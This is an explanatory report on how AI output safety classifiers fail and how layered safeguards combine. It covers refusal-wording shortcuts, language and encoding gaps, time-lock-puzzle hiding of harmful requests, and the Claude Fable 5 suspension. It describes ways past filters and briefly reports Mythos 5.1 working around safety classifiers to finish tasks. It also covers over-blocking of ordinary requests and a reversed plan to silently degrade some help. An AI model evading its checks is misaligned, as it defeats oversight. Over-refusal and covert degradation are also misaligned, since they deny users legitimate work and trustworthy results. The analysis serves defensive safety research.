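Anthropic describes the 0.050 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original 2025 system, which refused 0.38 percent of queries. The drop is smaller when compared with the oldest design in the table, a later version of that system that refused 0.073 percent. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused fewer queries than the production system. The measurements come from different models and periods, so small differences may reflect changes in what users asked.

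### Differences between the tests

The four designs protected three different models. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and two-stage cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to affect the comparison between the first two designs much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. That argument is weaker for the production system because its probe uses the protected model's activations, so changing the model also changes the classifier.

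The bounty also changed for the last two designs. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which probably made attacks easier to refine. They raised the rewards for methods that answered every question and lowered them for less universal ones. This may have discouraged people from submitting methods that answered six or seven questions, which still count as serious failures. The net effect of these changes could go either way, and the intervals don't include that uncertainty.

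A bounty also can't show what a more capable attacker could achieve. Participants found no method that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Automated attacks have since become a stronger test than the bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* state that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared the method with bounties run from April to September 2026 on its biological weapons classifiers. Results from human participants alone, including the single failure in 198,000 queries, may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker could find.

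## What output classifiers still miss

Counts of successful attacks show how often a classifier fails but not why. Some failures come from tendencies the classifier learned in training, and others involve text it never receives.

### Refusal wording mistaken for safety

A classifier can learn a shortcut, a pattern that usually gives the right answer on the training data but has nothing to do with harm. For example, HaloGuard 2.0 at first judged replies mostly by their prompts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) describe another shortcut, in which many classifiers treat refusal wording as evidence that the whole reply is harmless.

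The cause is how developers collect training examples. Safe replies to dangerous requests often come from models trained to refuse, and harmful replies from models without that training, so refusals and harm almost never occur in the same example. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are refusals, and none of those refusals is labeled harmful. In another set, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A classifier trained on either set can treat an apology as proof of safety with almost no loss of accuracy on that set.

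A model may decline a request in its first sentence and then answer it anyway. Of the 478,532 replies that Lenin and colleagues first collected to train HaloGuard, 7 percent partly refused and partly complied.

Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers from six families on the harmful replies in two public test sets, 282 in WildGuardTest and 394 in Aegis2. They inserted a one-sentence refusal at the beginning, middle or end of each reply without changing the harmful content. They tried three refusal sentences and, for comparison, three ordinary ones, such as a fact about France. They counted a failure when a classifier flagged the original reply but missed at least one of the three altered versions. The table shows the results for WildGuardTest with the sentence at the beginning.

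| Classifier | Training data | Failures, refusal sentence | Failures, ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These are shares of all harmful replies, including those the classifier missed from the start. WildGuard-7B originally caught 67.4 percent, so the inserted refusal made it miss more than half of the replies it had caught.

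The two classifiers trained on Aegis2 data reacted barely more to refusals than to ordinary sentences. That training set includes 5,200 additional safe replies, many of which explain a danger or steer the conversation elsewhere, so its safe replies don't all sound like refusals. The comparison supports Feng and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because the classifiers also differ in size and base model.

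Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, have the same weakness. When the refusal came at the beginning, the failure rate was 18.1 percent for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard and 6.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version. Smaller versions generally did worse in all three families tested at two sizes. This is a problem because small classifiers are the most practical for checking every reply.

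A refusal can also mislead a classifier when it comes at the end of a harmful reply. On Aegis2, a refusal there caused WildGuard-7B to fail on 59.4 percent of the harmful replies and the smaller Llama Guard to fail on 39.1 percent. A streaming classifier should be less vulnerable to a refusal at the end, since it may stop the reply before the refusal appears.

Some classifiers also label whether a reply is a refusal, but developers can't rely on that label to identify harmful replies that the classifier wrongly passes. When an inserted sentence made a classifier pass a harmful reply, the refusal label changed to match in only 19 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the classifier.

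Feng and colleagues repaired seven of the classifiers without retraining them. They used 300 examples of the error to find the internal components most responsible, then switched off between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of all components. When the refusal came at the beginning, the average failure rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent on WildGuardTest and from 20.4 to 4.1 percent on Aegis2. The classifiers still recognized genuine refusals nearly as well as before. The repair also reduced failures from refusals in the middle and at the end, although the search had used only refusals at the beginning. GuardReasoner-1B improved least and still failed on 11.7 percent of WildGuardTest. The search and these tests used the same three refusal sentences, so the figures don't show how well the repair works on other wordings.

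The other remedy is better training data. An earlier version of HaloGuard also passed harmful replies that opened with a refusal, so Lenin and colleagues added examples of harmful replies that refuse and then comply. But fixing one shortcut can create another. When they relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching harmful ones, the false positive rate halved but coverage fell by 17 points, because the classifier had begun to treat whole topics as safe. This remedy is also limited to shortcuts that developers have found.

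### Unfamiliar languages, scripts and encodings

Unfamiliar text can make an output classifier less reliable, much as it weakens a model's refusals. The model's replies rarely contain unusual token splits, but they may be in any language the model can write, or encoded if the user asked for that.

Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of HaloGuard on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. It missed 4.6 percent of the harmful replies in English, 12.0 percent in Thai and 22.2 percent in Hindi, even though its training data included all three languages. False positives also rose, from 4.7 percent in English to 12.8 percent in Hindi, so changing the threshold can't fix the problem for Hindi speakers. These results probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, since the researchers based some of the training data on its failures on this benchmark.

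A classifier with high overall accuracy can still miss many harmful replies. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on a different classifier, includes multilingual results for Llama Guard 3. On one benchmark, Llama Guard 3 classified 92 percent of replies correctly, and 96 percent of those it flagged were harmful, but it missed 43 percent of the harmful replies.

Larger classifiers don't reliably help in the languages where classifiers miss the most. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on hateful statements that contain no slurs or profanity. In English, a small Qwen3Guard model missed 15 percent of the statements and a model 13 times its size missed 9 percent. In Hindi written in Latin letters, the small model missed 72 percent and the large one 77 percent. The researchers presented the statements as user prompts, and these classifiers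 are not designed to moderate hate speech, so the figures are better evidence of the gap between languages than of how often the classifiers miss harmful replies.

Damaged text can cause false alarms as well as misses. Russian speakers sometimes type with the keyboard set to English, which turns each word into a string of unrelated letters. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small classifier on Russian text that included this error. The classifier still flagged 26.2 percent of harmless requests typed this way, compared with 1.6 percent of undamaged ones.

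The researchers tested damaged text only in requests, but they also ran 15 classifiers on undamaged Russian replies. The share of harmful replies missed ranged from 16 percent for their own classifier to 69 percent for Llama Guard 4. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set contained only about 60 harmful replies and the software presented each one as if a user had written it.

The usual remedy is to train on more kinds of text, with both harmful and harmless examples of each. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an input classifier from the same company as HaloGuard 2.0, shows why both types of example are necessary. Training on English alone left the classifier prone to missing translated harmful prompts. When its developers added translations of only the harmful examples, it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather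 is nice today". Balancing harmful and harmless examples in each language addressed both problems.

Few developers can collect balanced data for every language. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier that is trained on 13 languages, chosen from groups of similar languages, and is meant to cover 100. The classifier relies on machine translation, which doesn't reproduce the way people mix languages or write one language in another's script.

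The service can decode encoded text before classifying it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier caught 7 of 100 harmful prompts in a standard encoding before they were decoded, and all 100 afterward. Decoding should also help with replies, but only if the software recognizes the code.

*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a more general test for prompts, based on the average number of characters per token. The question about the sleeping cat has 30 characters and eight tokens, or 3.75 characters per token, while encoded text usually splits into much shorter tokens. A service could also apply this test to replies with very little computation. But it would tend to flag languages that the tokenizer splits into short tokens, such as Gujarati under Qwen's tokenizer, so using it to trigger a closer check is safer than using it to block replies.

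### What the policy leaves out

An output classifier checks only for the kinds of harm its developers chose. In 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
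| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |
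| Out of scope | Scams without malware, cheating in games, web scraping, theft from cryptocurrency wallets | Not covered by these classifiers, though others block some of it |

Some of these lines separate activities that look very similar in text. For example, debugging malware is prohibited, while reverse engineering it is benign. In a penetration test, a company authorizes someone to break into its own systems, often using the same techniques as a criminal. Anthropic says the test differs from a crime in who is doing the work and with what permission. The text of a reply rarely shows either, so Anthropic expects to block both authorized tests and criminal attacks for now.

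A vulnerability's category can also change over time. One that only Fable 5 could find belongs in the second category, but it moves to the third once other tools can find it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed it before then would have given attackers something new, whereas today every scanner detects it. The output would be the same in both cases, so a classifier can't determine from the text alone how dangerous that output is.

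Differences in policy also make test results hard to compare. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard had made on public benchmarks. They traced 18.1 percent at least partly to differences between their policy and the benchmark's, and 19.4 percent to wrong labels. For instance, HaloGuard treats a rude reply as safe if it gives no harmful help, so its measured coverage is of little use for a service meant to block insults.

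Some newer classifiers, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, accept a written policy along with the text, so a developer can add a new kind of harm to the policy without retraining the classifier. Someone still has to foresee the harm and describe it, and even a better description can't establish who has permission to do what. That requires access controls, which Anthropic uses alongside its classifiers.

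### Harm outside the checked text

Even a perfect classifier can judge only the text it receives. HaloGuard 2.0 receives one prompt and one reply. Anthropic's exchange classifier uses the whole conversation so far, but someone working towards a dangerous goal can spread their questions over several conversations. They might ask about one step each week, and each question might be normal for a chemistry student.

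Whether a message is harmful can depend on its context. In an example from Sabadin and colleagues, a message asking a child to keep some chats secret from a parent is harmless if an older sibling is planning a surprise, but alarming if the sender is an adult the child doesn't know. They know of no public test set, in any language, that pairs harmless and harmful contexts for the same message in grooming, coercion or scams, so it is unclear how well current systems distinguish them.

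A service can look for patterns across a user's past conversations. This may come too late to prevent the first harm, and it fails if the person uses several accounts or several companies' models. It also reduces privacy because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, a system that needs more context exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis.

Models also produce text that never appears in the chat. If an agent writes a report to a file and then tells the user that the file is ready, a classifier that checks only the chat message receives that one harmless sentence and not the report. Similarly, HiveTraceGuard-Pro can't detect a malicious instruction in a document that the software never passes to it.

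A classifier may also not cover a model's hidden reasoning. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard only on final replies. They expect it to need new training data for reasoning, because a model may discuss a dangerous request for several hundred tokens before declining it, and the current data contains no text like that.

A natural remedy is to check every channel with a classifier trained on similar text. Qwen3Guard already accepts reasoning as input, and Alfano and colleagues built their probe for agent sessions. But checking more channels means processing more text and risking more false alarms, and classifiers can still miss a series of commands that look harmless individually but do damage together.

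### Harmless parts and disguised replies

Better data and wider access would reduce all these gaps, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can close them completely, partly because someone can assemble something harmful from harmless parts.

It begins with the premise that a harmful text *w* consists of parts *e*₁ to *eₙ*, put together according to a plan *S*:

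*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*)

Each part is harmless by itself, so a useful model should provide it. For instance, many functions in a malicious program also occur in ordinary software. The argument also assumes that the user can request each part in a separate conversation, that the filter judges each conversation on its own, and that the user knows the plan. Under these assumptions, the filter passes every part and the user ends up with *w*.

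The argument is valid, but its importance depends on how often its premises hold. It assumes that the user knows which parts to request and how to combine them, which is a strong assumption. For example, no filter can ban individual letters, and any text can be built from them, but a user who knows which letters to request already has the text. The argument matters in practice only where the parts are hard to produce and the plan for combining them is easy to find. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the risk has to be assessed case by case. The argument also assumes that the filter judges each conversation separately, and monitoring that links a user's conversations would undermine that assumption.

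They also argue that, because replies can be disguised, a filter must either block everything or allow everything. The argument assumes that a harmful text remains harmful in a code the reader can undo, that the model can follow instructions for any such code, and that the filter has no information about which codes the reader knows. For any harmless text *a* and harmful text *b*, some code turns *b* into *a*. The filter can't distinguish a harmless *a* from a disguised *b*, so to block every disguised *b* it has to block *a* too. The same reasoning applies to every other text.

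This result depends on counting every code that the reader could conceivably know. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover filters that also use the prompt, where instructions for a code would normally appear. An exchange classifier is such a filter, but it still has to interpret the instructions.

Glukhov and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permissible. The theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a classifier that recognizes most harmful programs.

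### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that filters usually have far less computing power than the models they protect. Its main theorem concerns input filters and makes four assumptions.

The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) express this gap by allowing the model *t* steps and the filter *t*^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model used a trillion steps, the filter could use only a million. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals and that it must accept ordinary prompts, of which there are a great many.

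The remaining assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist, which someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a long calculation. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and publishes *n* and another number *r*. The solution is the remainder when *r* to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r*, square the result, and so on, *t* times. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

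The creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Suppose *p* is 3, *q* is 11, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, so *n* is 33. The slow method takes ten squarings. The creator instead divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use primes that are hundreds of digits long.

Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can lock a dangerous request in such a puzzle and hide it in a prompt that looks ordinary. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, but the model has enough time to recover the request and answer it.

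Ball and colleagues proved that there is a model for which every filter of this kind fails. They constructed that model for the proof and gave it a special procedure for finding and solving the puzzles. They concede that this may seem contrived but argue that an external filter ought to work for any model. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the theorem supports. In small experiments, though, disguised requests usually got past two lightweight filters more often than plain ones did.

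A second theorem covers output filters, including those that receive the prompt. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, states that for any model, there is a second model of similar speed whose replies are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

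The theorem measures harm by a reply's long-term effects in the world, and it allows this measure to require far more computation than the filter can perform. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that would subtly exclude certain kinds of clients. They also say that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. The theorem therefore has little bearing on plainly written weapon instructions, which an expert can recognize from the text alone. It is more relevant to plans and programs whose effects even experts can't predict.

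Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Their theorems don't establish this, because they show that input filters much weaker than the model can fail, not that equally powerful ones would succeed. The theorems also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so they don't cover probes, which use its activations. A probe might detect a hidden request once the model has recovered it, but this isn't guaranteed.

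### Raising the cost of an attack

One reply to these arguments is that a practical defense doesn't have to be perfect. Glukhov and colleagues take this view themselves, comparing filtering to computer security, where engineers use access controls and monitoring to manage problems they can't fully solve.

In the most extreme case, a model that could give only two different replies could still, in principle, reveal a forbidden text at a rate of one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, giving the service many chances to notice.

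Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks also treats failure as a matter of degree. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A technique that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero for ease of obtaining it.

The effort needed for an attack can fall suddenly, because a method that may take one person months to find can then be copied by everyone else. Ball and colleagues also warn against dismissing weaknesses that seem theoretical. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a type of flaw that had once seemed only theoretical. Making attacks harder protects best against people with little time or skill, and least against a well-funded group that needs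 only one success.

### Checks and blind spots

The table compares how four kinds of check handle these blind spots. Few experiments have tested probes or monitoring on them, so the entries for those two are mostly inferences from the information each one receives.

| Blind spot | Classifier that reads only the reply | Exchange classifier | Probe | Monitoring across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
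| Refusal wording in a harmful reply | Probably misled | Often misled, less after repair or better training | Unknown | Depends on the classifier it uses |
| Rare languages and scripts | More misses and false alarms | More misses and false alarms | May benefit from the model's knowledge of the language | Depends on the classifier and reviewers |
| Encoded replies | Misses codes it can't undo | May learn the code from the prompt | May detect harm that the model itself represents | May notice repeated use of codes |
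| Harm outside the policy | Missed | Missed | Missed | Reviewers may notice it |
| Harm spread over conversations | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detectable within one account |
| Tool calls and hidden reasoning | Missed unless the service passes them on | Missed unless the service passes them on | Activations exist, but training must cover them | Detectable if the service records them |
| Harm that depends on later events | Missed | Missed | Probably missed | May become clear afterwards |

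## What the layers catch together, and how often they block harmless requests

Services stack several checks because each one misses something. How much harm gets through depends on each check's miss rate and on how often the checks fail on the same requests. Adding checks also makes it more likely that a harmless request is blocked, since any one of them can block it.

### How miss rates combine

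Suppose a dangerous request has to get past the model's refusal and then past an output classifier. Let *R* be the event that the model fails to refuse, and *C* the event that the classifier misses the harmful reply. The chance that both fail is

*P*(*R* and *C*) = *P*(*R*) × *P*(*C* | *R*)

The last factor is the classifier's miss rate on replies that got past refusal. Each further check adds another factor, its miss rate on whatever got past every earlier check.

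If the model fails to refuse 10 percent of dangerous requests and the classifier misses 5 percent of harmful replies regardless of the request, 0.5 percent of dangerous requests get past both. If the classifier instead misses 40 percent of the replies that get past refusal, 4 percent get past both, eight times as many.

A developer could measure the same 5 percent miss rate for the classifier in both cases. Suppose the developer tests it on answers from a model without safety training, which refuses nothing. The classifier could miss 40 percent of the answers to requests that the deployed model fails to refuse, and only about 1 percent of the other answers. Its overall miss rate would still be 5 percent, but most of the answers it missed would be to requests that the deployed model also fails to refuse.

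This can happen even if neither failure causes the other. In the invented figures below, the two failures are independent within each kind of request.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Refusal fails | Classifier misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Unusual strings | 10% | 82% | 41% | 33.6% |
| All requests | 100% | 10% | 5% | 3.4% |

Multiplying the two layers' average miss rates gives 0.5 percent, but the true rate at which requests get past both layers is nearly seven times that, because both do badly on the same tenth of the requests. An adversary who sends only unusual strings can get a third of them through. Developers therefore need to measure the joint miss rate separately for each kind of input.

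### Layers that read the same string

Few published tests run several layers on the same unusual strings. In the next table, experiments support the entries for refusal, but the other entries are mostly inferences from what each layer reads. All entries are for a setup in which every classifier except the probe runs as a separate program and receives text.

| Layer | Same text cut into unusual tokens | Misspellings and stray characters |
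|---|---|---|
| Model's refusal | Weakened | Weakened |
| Input classifier | Unaffected, because it tokenizes the text again | Exposed to the same string |
| Probe | Exposed, perhaps less as the reply goes on | Exposed, perhaps less as the reply goes on |
| Exchange classifier | Unaffected | Exposed, but it also reads the reply |
| Classifier that reads only the reply | Unaffected | Unaffected if the reply is ordinary text |

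A model that misinterprets an unusual prompt may still write ordinary text, which an output classifier can judge normally. In Wolf and colleagues' test, OLMo-2-7B gave unsafe replies to 19.5 percent of misspelled requests. If a classifier that checked only the replies missed 5 percent of the unsafe ones, unsafe replies to about 1 percent of the requests would get past both layers.

An exchange classifier also reads the misspelled prompt. A probe is tied more closely to the model's refusal because both depend on the same activations. Wolf and colleagues' refusal probe missed most harmful requests when a search had chosen where to split the text into tokens.

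Even a classifier that never reads the prompt could do worse after an unusual string. The string may weaken a refusal without removing it, so that the model apologizes and then answers anyway. Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording makes many classifiers pass harmful replies, so the classifier could miss this kind of answer. Developers may also train both layers on similar examples. If neither training set contains Hindi in Latin letters, for instance, both layers are likely to be weak on it.

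A model working as an agent can also undermine another layer directly. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers during internal use, apparently to finish the user's task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs.

Measuring the overlap would take few examples. A developer could collect 50 harmful replies that followed unusual strings and run the output classifier on them. The classifier would miss two or three of them at a miss rate of 5 percent, and about 20 at a rate of 40 percent.

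### A test with the classifiers switched off

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes closest to directly testing separate layers. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several versions of OpenAI's model three weeks before its public release in November. The versions had the same underlying model but different safeguards. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help an agent evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders.

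With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of these requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. With production safeguards on, the system blocked every request. The classifiers therefore caught every request the model failed to refuse, a conditional miss rate of zero on this test.

The classifiers also hid the problem, because an outside tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a perfect score and no sign that one layer had almost stopped working. SecureBio reported the failure to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off. The repair matters because attackers can get past classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted customers, leaving only the model's refusals as a safeguard.

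This result supports stacking layers, but only for one recognizable kind of task, and the test was not designed to measure failures on unusual strings. Even if a check stops all of *n* independent attempts, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3 percent after 100 attempts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95 percent of the harmful exchanges and 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. The second rate is the same as the overall refusal rate of Anthropic's production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The classifier raises 95 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so only 16 percent of its flags are correct.

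In general, if a share *h* of exchanges is harmful, coverage is *c* and the false-flag rate is *f*, the share of flags that are correct is

*hc* / [*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

The same classifier can look excellent or poor depending on *h*.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
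| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 250 | 99.9% |

The last row resembles a typical test set, in which about half of the examples are harmful. Results on such a set are a poor guide to how many blocked users had done nothing wrong, and they don't justify treating a single flag as proof of bad intent. If every exchange came from a different person, a service that suspended accounts after one flag would punish about five innocent people for each guilty one in the case with 100 harmful exchanges.

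Adding layers raises the number of false refusals. If several checks can each block a reply and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *fₖ*)

Three classifiers that each wrongly block 0.05 percent of exchanges would together wrongly block about 1,500 in a million if their mistakes didn't overlap. If they all made the same mistakes on harmless requests, the total would stay at 500. But if they also missed the same harmful requests, the stack would catch fewer of them.

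Long conversations also increase the chance of a false alarm. At a rate of 0.05 percent per exchange, about 1.5 percent of harmless sessions with 30 exchanges would have at least one false alarm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it reported that more than 95 percent of sessions had no classifier intervention (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). If 5 percent of sessions had an intervention over 30 exchanges each, the rate would be about 0.17 percent per exchange, though some of those interventions may have been justified.

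### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share an underlying model that is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice.

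Amazon researchers then found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Friday, June 12, after learning of the report, the US government immediately barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using either model, under export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

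Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company argued that one narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because every safeguard in use has some narrow weakness. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

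Anthropic's main factual defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. It repeated the tests on weaker models and reported that many of them, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

But it did reveal a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only as a precaution. That description fits finding simple flaws better than writing exploit code, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development among the high-risk cybersecurity uses it means to block. The harmless outcome also gave the government little assurance that the same technique would fail on more dangerous tasks.

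Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the technique. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

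Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99 percent figure covers only the one technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones.

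The repair also made the classifier flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users reported that it performed worse than before, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. More frequent switches to Opus 4.8 could explain some of those reports, though that is only a guess.

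### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless. The company calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the number of harmful requests the classifiers miss by accident and gives some protection against jailbreaks.

Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger and blocks everything above 0.8. A request to build a working chain of exploits scores 0.95, and a harmless debugging question that mentions a security flaw scores 0.5. Someone then finds a disguise that lowers every score by 0.3, so the exploit request scores 0.65 and gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.4, the classifier blocks the exploit request even when it is disguised. It also blocks the undisguised debugging question, so the disguise now helps only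 with that question, lowering its score to 0.2.

The lower threshold has turned a serious jailbreak into what Anthropic calls a minor one, which unblocks only requests inside the margin. It also makes the classifier block the debugging question whenever someone asks it plainly. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

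The margin works best against disguises that lower scores only a little. It would not help against one that lowered the exploit request's score from 0.95 to 0.05. Some unusual strings could have effects that large, since a few of the token cuts that Wolf and colleagues tried had far larger effects than the rest. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent measurement for a deployed classifier.

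### Complaints about blocked requests and hidden safeguards

The government worried that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, but many users complained that they were too strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though it later got a normal answer. The newsletter *AI Waves 13* describes complaints from security professionals. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM found that Fable 5 refused almost any request related to cybersecurity, even one to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche reported that a request for secure code triggered a downgrade.

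The classifiers also read search results, files and stored memories, so a user could lose access to Fable 5 because of text somebody else wrote. Rewording a question is therefore less likely to prevent a false alarm, and damaged or unusual text can reach the classifiers without the user's knowledge.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100 percent. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic says its layered defence needs this policy so that staff can study successful jailbreaks and stop them.

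The sharpest criticism concerned Anthropic's plan, at launch, to reduce the quality of Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the users affected. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, found the visible filters frustrating but consistent with the company's stated aims. He objected to the hidden safeguard because users could no longer trust the model's work, and because it seemed to protect Anthropic's competitive position more than the public. *AI Waves 13* recounts a practical objection from the research platform alphaXiv, that a researcher who gets a poor result from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether the idea, the implementation or the provider is to blame.

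Anthropic reversed the decision within two days and began openly sending flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation, which describes a trade-off that applies to safeguards generally. People can probe a visible safeguard and learn from each block, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic said it had chosen an invisible safeguard for speed and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

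The change did affect harmless users. In a discussion under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user said that the answer was good and that they knew about the switch only from the notice. For many tasks, a fallback is therefore better for the user than an outright refusal, but it still denies people the model they chose.

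Anthropic conceded in its launch announcement that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal, and promised to reduce false alarms. It argued that releasing the model anyway would let most people use it immediately, while the alternative was to withhold it from everyone until the classifiers improved. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary policy, but whether it holds up depends on how quickly false alarms fall and whether the classifiers still catch as much harmful content after the changes.

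### Changes in August and September

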